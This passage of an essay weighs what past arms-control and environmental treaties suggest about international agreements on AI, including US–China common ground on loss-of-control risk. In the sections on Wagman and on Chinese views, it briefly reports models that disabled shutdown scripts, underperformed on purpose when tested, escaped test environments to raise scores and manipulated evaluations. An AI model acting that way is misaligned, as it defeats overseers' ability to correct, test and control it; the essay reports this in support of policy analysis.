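The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not, so the treaty has never bound many of the largest armies. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, Myanmar's army has used them for years, and about a dozen countries outside the treaty still make them or reserve the right to.

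The parties have nevertheless destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries that produce them has fallen from over 50, and legal exports have almost stopped. Destruction is easier to document than most effects of treaties, because parties report it and destroyed mines cannot be used later. Some non-parties also changed their behaviour. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the public campaign that led to the treaty may also explain US restraint. That restraint lapsed in 2024, when the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

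In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already decided in 2024 to quit a separate treaty on cluster munitions, citing the threat from Russia. A critic of the withdrawals, writing in Responsible Statecraft, argues that the muted response of Lithuania's allies to that first exit is to blame, because it showed other governments that they could leave with few consequences.

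The withdrawals are good evidence for the realists. The five governments kept the treaty while they felt safe and left when they thought their survival might depend on mines. Yet they gave the required six months' notice instead of cheating, and the treaty had real effects while they were members. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now has to build up a new stock. The treaty was therefore not futile, but it left Finland worse prepared.

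### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The negotiators feared leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to countries outside the treaty. If only some countries limited CFCs, factories could move to the others and sell the same products back.

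The protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from these countries. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and stop buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the protocol's limits anyway.

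Trade restrictions on non-members give a country more reason to join a treaty as membership grows. Suppose staying out saves a country 2 in costs, and its trade in the restricted goods is worth 5. If a share *s* of that trade is with members, the country loses 5*s* by staying out, so it does better to join only when *s* is above 0.4. Each country that joins also increases what the remaining non-members lose by staying out. These numbers are invented, but they show why a treaty of this kind needs a large enough group of founding members, and why it can grow quickly once it has one.

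China and India refused to join at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. The penalty for staying out was introduced at around the same time as the fund, so it is hard to say how much each influenced their decisions. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Countries have now phased out almost 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

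People cheated on the Montreal Protocol too. Smugglers sold CFCs during the 1990s. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists had discovered the problem without inspecting factories because they could measure the gas in the air.

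Some of the early progress would have happened without the protocol. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and chemical companies were working on substitutes. But China and India probably would not have given up CFCs when they did without the trade restrictions, the money and the expectation that everyone else was doing the same.

### What good compliance proves

International lawyers often say that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, warn that nobody can verify this. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. In their view, the realist claim that states break treaties whenever it suits them is just as hard to test, so each side starts from an assumption.

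Chayes and Chayes prefer to assume that states tend to comply, because states negotiate treaties to fit their interests and need not sign those that don't. Officials also have limited time, so they follow an existing rule instead of weighing its pros and cons again every week. Inside a government, anyone who proposes to break a treaty openly has a lot of persuading to do. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is usually vague wording, a lack of money or competent officials, or changed circumstances, and less often deliberate cheating. Because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, they recommend clearer rules, practical help and more openness about what each state is doing.

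They also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which depends on what the treaty is meant to protect. This is the most direct reply to the demand for universal compliance, and it fits the ozone case well, where a few illegal factories delayed recovery slightly but didn't prevent it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but deny that this proves much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they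 expect everyone to break. Because of this selection problem, high compliance may only show that states promised what they would have done anyway.

Chayes and Chayes point out in a footnote that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment, and illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Cutting tariffs benefits both, but as the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. In their example, where each country values next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's, a treaty that cuts tariffs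 by 5 per cent survives if the victim of cheating retaliates for two periods. Longer retaliation can support deeper cuts, but even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

Researchers have several ways to find out whether a treaty changed behaviour or merely recorded it:

- They can compare what states did with a baseline, such as their behaviour when they signed or the trend before that. Nixon's decision in 1969 fails this test as evidence for the Biological Weapons Convention.
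- They can match similar states inside and outside a treaty, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did.
- They can watch what happens when a state's interests change. Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty when theirs did, which suggests that the treaty alone was not holding them.
- They can check whether deep treaties contain more enforcement than shallow ones. Across a set of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and enforcement is 0.74, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.

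That last figure supports Downs and colleagues, but it doesn't show that enforcement caused the cooperation. Governments that are serious about solving a problem may be more willing to write penalties into the treaty.

The selection problem also applies to AI. If companies signed a pledge to run tests that they already run, full compliance would make nobody safer. A demanding limit on what they may build could make people much safer, but companies would have much stronger reasons to break it, and the good compliance record of easy treaties would be little evidence that they would keep it.

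### The largest statistical study

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of the evidence in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, and most treaties fared badly in it. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier answered "Not really" when asked whether treaties work. Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that over ten years the team found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. It then combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones.

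Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable benefit on average, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring the terms.

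Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. This favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who trust openness and help more than punishment. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to have less effect, perhaps because each additional government wants some provision weakened.

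These results don't show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Montreal Protocol failed. An average over dozens of treaties can hide a few successes, and Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties have either not worked or lack rigorous study. The team combined very different outcomes by converting them into a common statistic that reflects how clearly an effect differs from zero. That statistic is a poor measure of how much good a treaty did, and a treaty that prevented one nuclear war would be worth more than a hundred that achieved nothing. The method also works poorly for treaties that nearly every country has joined, because few non-members are left for comparison.

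Economists also disagree about whether membership of the World Trade Organization increases trade, and have done since the first study of the question found no significant effect.

More surprisingly, studies found larger effects when a country signed a treaty than when it ratified it or when the treaty came into legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think that governments may change their behaviour more because of the negotiations and the attention than because of any legal duty. If so, even the Paris Call, which has no legal force, might do some good. But governments may also sign when they were already about to change course, which is the selection problem again.

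Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. That seems too strong as a general rule, since parties to the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed mines even though they faced no significant penalties. But it is a reasonable warning to anyone drafting a treaty that would require powerful states to give up something they want.

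### Which conditions AI shares

The treaties that had the most effect tended to cover things that few producers could make and outsiders could detect. They could also penalise states that refused to join or cheated, and they required most members to give up little. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule or to separate the effects of these conditions.

| Treaty or proposal | Few producers | Detectable from outside | Penalties | Cost of restraint |
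|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Mostly | Sanctions, sometimes force | Low for most states, high for those with nuclear-armed enemies |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Rarely | Almost none | Low for states with nuclear weapons |
| Mine Ban Treaty | No | Use, but not always production | Almost none | Low in peacetime, high under threat of invasion |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, in the air | Trade restrictions | Low once substitutes existed |
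| Limits on frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | Some, in Europe and through chip controls | High |

Of the conditions that help a treaty work, AI best meets that of having few producers, since the few frontier developers all depend on advanced chips that only a few factories can make. But a finished model is a file, so once a developer releases an open-weight model or a thief steals a closed one, copying it takes almost no effort. Every country that wants enriched uranium, by contrast, has to make it or physically obtain it.

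Detection is harder to judge. The largest data centres are as conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant, but smaller ones are not. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, was written by people who want to ban superintelligence. It would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in an ordinary office. Finke points out that even a cap on the computing power used in training would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. In that respect AI is closer to biology, where much of the danger lies in knowledge and in laboratories that also do legitimate work.

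The EU AI Act and American controls on chip exports already impose penalties. But the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions could grow stronger because its early members accounted for most of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement without the United States or China would have to penalise one of the two countries that dominate the industry, and the lost trade would hurt its members too.

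AI compares worst with the subjects of earlier treaties on the cost of restraint. Refrigerators work without CFCs, and most countries never had much use for a nuclear bomb. Finke describes AI as combining the possibility of human extinction, as with nuclear and biological weapons, with the economic sacrifice that environmental treaties demand. That sacrifice comes mainly from limits on how capable models may become. Rules on testing or theft cost far less, but by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues they might also change less.

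The world could also survive some failures of all four treaties. Soviet scientists prepared smallpox for war and North Korea built nuclear weapons. Both made the world more dangerous, but neither ended civilisation. If Anyone Builds It credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but argues that a single superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons. On that view, a treaty that stopped all but four countries from building one would have failed completely.

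## Whether states must agree on values or only on catastrophes

States can't keep an agreement to align AI until they have settled what an aligned system should do. McBride and Thierer think disagreement on that question would make AI treaties fail even if nobody cheated. Few people object to aligning AI with democracy or transparency, they write, but most proposals leave open what those words require in practice and who decides what counts as "safe" or "fair". They cite research that found people in most countries disagree about what an aligned model looks like. If even small communities can't agree, they argue, nations with different beliefs and traditions are much less likely to.

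McBride and Thierer also worry about what would happen if nations did agree. Limiting what AI systems can do may also limit what people can say and learn with them. The First Amendment restricts the US government's power to impose such limits, and they fear that other countries would press Americans to give up part of that protection in the name of alignment.

The disagreement they describe is real, but a treaty may not have to resolve it.

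### How much people disagree about AI

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied the preferences of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. These preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading models, so a user could try every model and still not find one that behaved as they wanted. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) recorded how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models in about 8,000 conversations. The models' rankings depended partly on who rated them. But the study deliberately steered many of the conversations towards values and controversial subjects, so its results probably overstate how much people disagree about ordinary requests.

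*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) shows differences between countries most clearly. Awad and colleagues asked internet users whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People nearly everywhere preferred to save humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. The preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations.

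People can also agree more than their politics would suggest. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The voters split into two groups with different outlooks, but both supported most of the rules.

These studies support McBride and Thierer's premise better than their conclusion. They measure what people think about politics, tone or whom a car should save, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone wants an AI system that escapes its operators. A government also doesn't need a united public to sign a treaty. The United States has tax treaties with dozens of countries, even though Americans disagree bitterly about taxes.

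### Values, procedures and outcomes

An agreement on values would settle how AI systems should behave in every area, including how they should weigh free speech against public order. An agreement on procedures would require developers to take certain steps, such as testing a model before release, without settling every question about how the model should behave. An agreement on outcomes would commit all parties to preventing specific events that they all want to avoid.

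Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) concedes that states will never fully agree on one definition of AI safety. China, for example, defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty and social stability than Western governments do. China still took part in the first two AI safety summits, and scientists from 30 countries, including China, contributed to an international report on AI safety that didn't promote a single definition.

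Procedures have spread further than shared definitions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by a Geneva security institute, finds that governments with very different politics increasingly want developers to test frontier models before release and report serious accidents quickly. New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report, and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release.

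However, shared procedures can hide a disagreement about values. Two countries could both require tests before release, while one tests for help with making pathogens and the other for criticism of the ruling party. A useful agreement on procedures therefore has to specify what developers are testing for, which requires agreement on at least some outcomes.

### Overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under laws they all accept. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. For example, a Baptist may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks the state should not promote religion.

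Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse, rather than for the one true moral theory to build into machines. He thought human rights might supply some of these principles.

Washington and Beijing may be unable to agree even on human rights. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), contrasts Western countries, which start from individual rights, with developing countries, which balance those rights against the public interest and put more weight on a fair chance to develop. The article appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal. Qing Yuan thinks these differences explain why governments draw different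 red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, and why goodwill doesn't automatically produce common rules.

A rule that humans must stay in control of AI has a better chance, because each government can support it for its own reasons. An American official might want to protect citizens from a system that nobody can stop. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes the AI race as inseparable, for Chinese leaders, from the need to preserve the Party's control. A system that no human could control would be outside the Party's control too.

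Rawls would have doubted that two rivals' acceptance of the same rule amounts to an overlapping consensus. He distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to do better by breaking it. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each would have suppressed the other given the chance. Realists would say that every agreement between great powers is such a truce. But a Catholic king who became strong enough to suppress Protestants got what he wanted by doing so, whereas a government that pulls ahead in AI gains nothing by losing control of its own system. It would still have reason to avoid that outcome after the balance of power changed, even if it were no longer willing to slow down.

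### Wagman's agreement on catastrophe

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the two countries need only "agreement on catastrophe". She doesn't expect them to agree soon on privacy, surveillance, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve. But neither country benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks.

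She would not wait until a model can do these things, since it may then be too late to intervene. The two governments would instead agree in advance on warning signs, which could include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate the tests that developers give them
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
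- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development methods that leave humans much less able to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing

If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would slow or pause particular kinds of work. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit for AI.

Governments can accept the proposal without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, an advantage she doesn't spell out. Suppose a catastrophe would do a country 100 times as much harm as a pause. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. A government that expects a reduction of five points will want to pause now, and one that expects a tenth of a point will refuse, although both consider the catastrophe equally terrible. Both could accept a promise to pause only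 if certain signs appear, because the worried government gets its pause when it matters and the sceptical one expects never to have to keep the promise.

That only works if the signs are precise and haven't appeared yet. Models already manipulate tests, and Wagman's wording is imprecise. A treaty that referred to "increasingly sophisticated" manipulation would leave each government to judge whether its own developers' models met that description.

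Computing power is easier to quantify. GCSP reports that South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs (arithmetic operations in training) as one reference point for identifying the most powerful systems. GCSP itself suggests an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold.

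### Losing control, as seen from Beijing

Losing control of an AI system fits Wagman's argument best, because the country that built the system would be among the victims. Chinese officials and scientists now discuss this danger openly.

Qing Yuan's article appeared on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) on 27 November, repeats the passage, so the editors evidently still stood by it after the summit.

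The warning's significance is uncertain. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knows of no stronger warning about human extinction in a Chinese publication of this standing. But some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the article may express the journal's own view without signalling a change in policy. The warning is also brief, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. Qing Yuan gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international institutions and export controls.

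China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* gives a better idea of what officials want developers to do. TC260, a national standards committee, released the third version on 14 September under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (Xinhua's website, 新华网, 2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the previous version, from 2025, already reflected growing concern about losing control of AI.

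TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and asks whether its development will outpace humans' ability to foresee and control it. TC260 describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, did worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. It wants AI to stay under human control at all times and calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. These positions are close to Wagman's list, but the same statement of principles makes promoting innovation the first priority.

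The framework isn't binding. In an interview for CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it guidance, but said regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That may matter a good deal in China, where companies have strong reasons to keep regulators happy.

Some Chinese scientists want firmer limits. *如何给智能体划边界？* (Xiao [肖], 2026) describes a speech in November by Fang Binxing, an engineer best known abroad as the father of the Great Firewall, which censors China's internet. Fang argued that an AI agent doesn't need consciousness to be dangerous. If it gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. He would let AI systems make plans, improve themselves, and use resources and tools. But they could not rewrite their ultimate goals, approve their own upgrades,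 expand their resources in a self-sustaining loop, or widen their own permissions. Many American safety researchers would accept all four limits while rejecting the Great Firewall, which is the kind of agreement Rawls had in mind.

The two countries' actions are less encouraging. Jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", even though TC260 has warned about recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". Amodei also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible, which gave China another reason to object. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who sees "more common ground than people might assume" between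 Amodei and the Chinese government. Also in September, Trump called fears of extinction a "hoax". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) observes that neither side agreed to slow anything down at the Washington summit.

So both governments would rather keep control of AI than lose it. They differ from advocates of a slowdown, and perhaps from each other, over how likely that loss is and how much they would give up to prevent it. McBride and Thierer's objection about values doesn't address this disagreement, which evidence could change.

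### Help with biological weapons

Almost no government disputes that AI could make it easier for a terrorist to design a new pathogen, according to GCSP. In May 2026 Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The two governments don't need the same values to want this, since an epidemic would spread to both countries whoever started it.

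McBride and Thierer disagree here too, on factual grounds. In January 2025 they cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new biological threats. If they were right, an agreement on the subject would be unnecessary but still possible.

The harder dispute is about open-weight models, where governments that want to prevent the same catastrophe can still disagree about the rule for preventing it. TC260 acknowledges that others can remove these models' safeguards and that developers can't push a repair to every copy. A strict rule against helping bioterrorists might therefore forbid the release of the most capable open-weight models, which would be hard for China to accept. Qing Yuan lists open-source sharing among the things countries should do more of. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers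 promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them.

An agreement about terrorists would also not cover governments' own weapons programmes. If a military laboratory used AI to design a pathogen, the system would be doing exactly what its developer intended, and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a state can hide such work for years.

### Censorship and surveillance

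Agreement on preventing catastrophes doesn't extend to censorship, which some governments consider a harm and others practice as policy. The Chinese standards committee TC260 counts it as a safety failure when a user tricks a model into producing illegal information. In China, that can include political criticism that the First Amendment protects in the United States. The same training methods can teach a model to refuse questions about nerve gas or about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, so agreement on alignment methods wouldn't settle which values models should follow.

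Chinese officials also rank the dangers differently. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. TC260 lists export controls by "certain countries" as a risk to AI safety, because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. If the American government endorsed the whole list, it would be condemning its own export controls.

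This creates a problem for anyone drafting a list of shared catastrophes. GCSP names four risks that it says nobody disputes, and one of them is large-scale persuasion and manipulation. Both governments might sign a clause against it, but Beijing could then invoke the clause against foreign criticism of the Party. McBride and Thierer warn of a similar danger, that authoritarian states use international agreements to weaken liberal norms. A narrow agreement would be safer without that clause, or with one limited to something specific, such as forged recordings of a head of government ordering an attack.

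Leaving censorship and surveillance out of a treaty about catastrophe means tolerating them, at least in that treaty. A Chinese model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen and reliably obeys its operators would pass every test in it. People who care about free expression would have to pursue it by other means.

### Whether a narrow agreement changes anything

An agreement limited to catastrophes would leave most of AI's current harms untouched, including fraud, discrimination and surveillance. Governments can deal with many of these at home. France doesn't need China's consent to forbid French employers to use a biased hiring system. International agreement matters most where one country's failure harms others, as with an escaped AI system or an epidemic. The two kinds of harm aren't fully separate, because companies export models with their developers' restrictions built in, but a country can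 avoid buying a censored chatbot more easily than it can keep out an epidemic.

A more damaging objection is that states would promise only what they already want to do. No government wants to lose control of its AI or help terrorists, so states might comply perfectly with a treaty against both without changing their behavior. Downs and colleagues identified this selection problem in other treaties.

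But a state can want an outcome without being willing to bear the burden of it alone. In the earlier example, two states raced although both preferred mutual restraint, and Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A narrow agreement can therefore be hard to keep. A promise to stop a training run worth billions when a warning sign appears covers very little of what AI does, but it would be far harder to keep than a long declaration on human dignity.

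GCSP answers that narrow agreements grow. States rarely begin with a complete system of rules for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they started with practical measures to reduce particular risks. These examples are encouraging but selective, because GCSP leaves out the agreements that stayed narrow.

Qing Yuan also recommends starting small, but at the opposite end from Wagman. Because broad agreement is out of reach for now, countries should first build trust by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This would be easier to negotiate, and officials who have worked together on floods may find it easier to talk about runaway AI. But it would be a poor test of either government's intentions, because neither gives up anything it values by sharing flood forecasts. An agreement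 on warning signs would be a better test, provided it specified in advance which work has to stop and who decides when.

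## How the danger changes as fewer systems are misaligned

The usual case for a partial agreement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agreement aligns some systems that would otherwise be misaligned.
2. The fewer misaligned systems there are, the less harm they do, or the fewer there are to contain.
3. So the agreement makes the world safer, even though it doesn't cover every system.

The first premise is false if the agreement only asks developers to do what they already do, which is the selection problem again. It can also be false for the world as a whole if developers outside the agreement speed up in response. The second premise depends on how AI systems cause harm, not on how states behave. It is clearly true for some harms but can be almost entirely false for others.

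### A peace treaty that doesn't need everyone

One proposed treaty seems to answer the demand for universality in a similar way. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) wants to prevent wars that a state might fight using a superintelligence, or that a superintelligence might start on its own. Draper writes that treaties are almost never universal, and he calls both "universal" and "global" in the name aspirational. The treaty would take effect once 40 members of the United Nations had ratified it, and a state could join by accepting just one of five optional protocols.

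This answer doesn't depend on having fewer misaligned systems, since the treaty wouldn't align any. Draper measures progress in deaths from armed conflict, and any war the treaty prevented would mean fewer deaths, whatever happened elsewhere. He also hopes that a superintelligence would see the treaty as evidence of what humanity wants and hold back from war. But a misaligned system could understand what humanity wants and still pursue something else.

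Draper concedes that one rogue state could undermine the treaty, but he argues that a state caught waging such a war would face "universal opprobrium and thus the most resistance". That would help only if the other states could still resist.

### Four ways in which efforts combine

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether AI safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from such a good whether or not they helped provide it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each developer is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. How much damage this does depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished cases where the outcome depends on the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, lists further types,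 including goods that bring no benefit until the total effort passes a threshold.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates Hirshleifer's three types with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on all the work put into it, the city's safety depends on the builders' total effort. If attackers climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best builder.

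Many everyday harms from AI add up. Suppose ten companies sell shopping agents, and each company's agents waste $10 million of their customers' money a year. If five companies fix their agents, the total waste falls from $100 million to $50 million. The second premise is exactly right in this case, and the five companies don't need the consent of the other five.

Help with biological weapons is closer to a weakest-link problem. If nine developers train their models to refuse and the tenth doesn't, a terrorist will use the tenth model. Getting five of ten careless developers to be careful achieves little while the other five remain careless. Public trust can work the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a few high-profile incidents anywhere could create enough unease to stop everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits.

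Safety research is often a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers and publishes it, every developer can use it, including those that contributed nothing, so very little is lost if only some of them take part in the research. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers may form a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. But the discovery makes a developer safer only if that developer uses the method.

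An incident-reporting system works only above a threshold of participation. Suppose ten developers have each seen the same kind of strange failure, and analysts need three reports to recognise a pattern. If only two developers share their reports, the analysts will miss it, but three reports are enough. Harms can have thresholds too. A few badly designed trading agents may have no visible effect on a stock market, but if such agents handled a third of all trades, they might crash it. An agreement that kept them below the critical share would prevent the crash entirely.

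### Who makes the effort

The four types also give developers different reasons to be careful. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good much less when the weakest link determines the outcome, and underprovide it more when the best shot does. In a weakest-link problem, people can't leave the work to others, because no one else's effort can replace theirs.

Varian works this out for systems whose reliability depends on several people. To illustrate the result, suppose that three developers each value a safe world at 1. An effort of *x* makes the world safe with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, and a unit of effort costs the first developer 0.05, the second 0.1 and the third 0.3. A developer with cost *c* who acts alone stops when the chance of safety reaches 1 − *c*, because further effort would cost more than it gains.

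If safety depends on the developers' total effort, the developer with the lowest cost does all the work, the other two do nothing, and the chance of safety is 95 per cent. If it depends on the weakest link, there is no point in doing more than the developer with the highest cost, so the chance is at most 70 per cent. Adding a fourth developer with a cost of 0.6 leaves the first figure at 95 per cent but lowers the second to 40 per cent. A growing number of developers therefore makes weakest-link problems in particular worse, because each newcomer might be the least willing to take care.

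Fear of a careless partner makes this worse. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a developer that expects another to make no effort has no reason to make any either. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people had to reach a target together without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty didn't affect contributions when the result depended on their total. It did a lot of harm when the result depended on the lowest contribution, because the others couldn't make up for one person who gave too little. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of reaching the target in both cases, especially the second.

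That is mildly encouraging for non-binding declarations such as the Paris Call. But people in an experiment play for small sums and face no military rivals. The pledges would also have to come from the least careful developers, who have the least interest in making them. Sandler recommends helping the weakest participants improve, since the strong ones gain nothing by doing more. A company that wanted to prevent AI-assisted bioterrorism might therefore do more good by giving its safeguards to a careless competitor than by improving its own.

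### When one failure is enough

A strict weakest-link rule leaves out luck, since a careless developer may never cause a catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability that any one misaligned system causes a catastrophe during some period, and suppose there are *k* such systems, which fail independently. Each system avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

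| Misaligned systems | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 97% | over 99.999% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 23% | 83% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 51% | 99% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 30% | 90% |

When each system is fairly safe, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. If *p* is 5 per cent, going from ten misaligned systems to five cuts the total risk from 40 to 23 per cent, which is a very good reason to sign an agreement. If *p* is 90 per cent, the same cut makes no practical difference, and even going from five systems to one lowers the risk only from 99.999 to 90 per cent.

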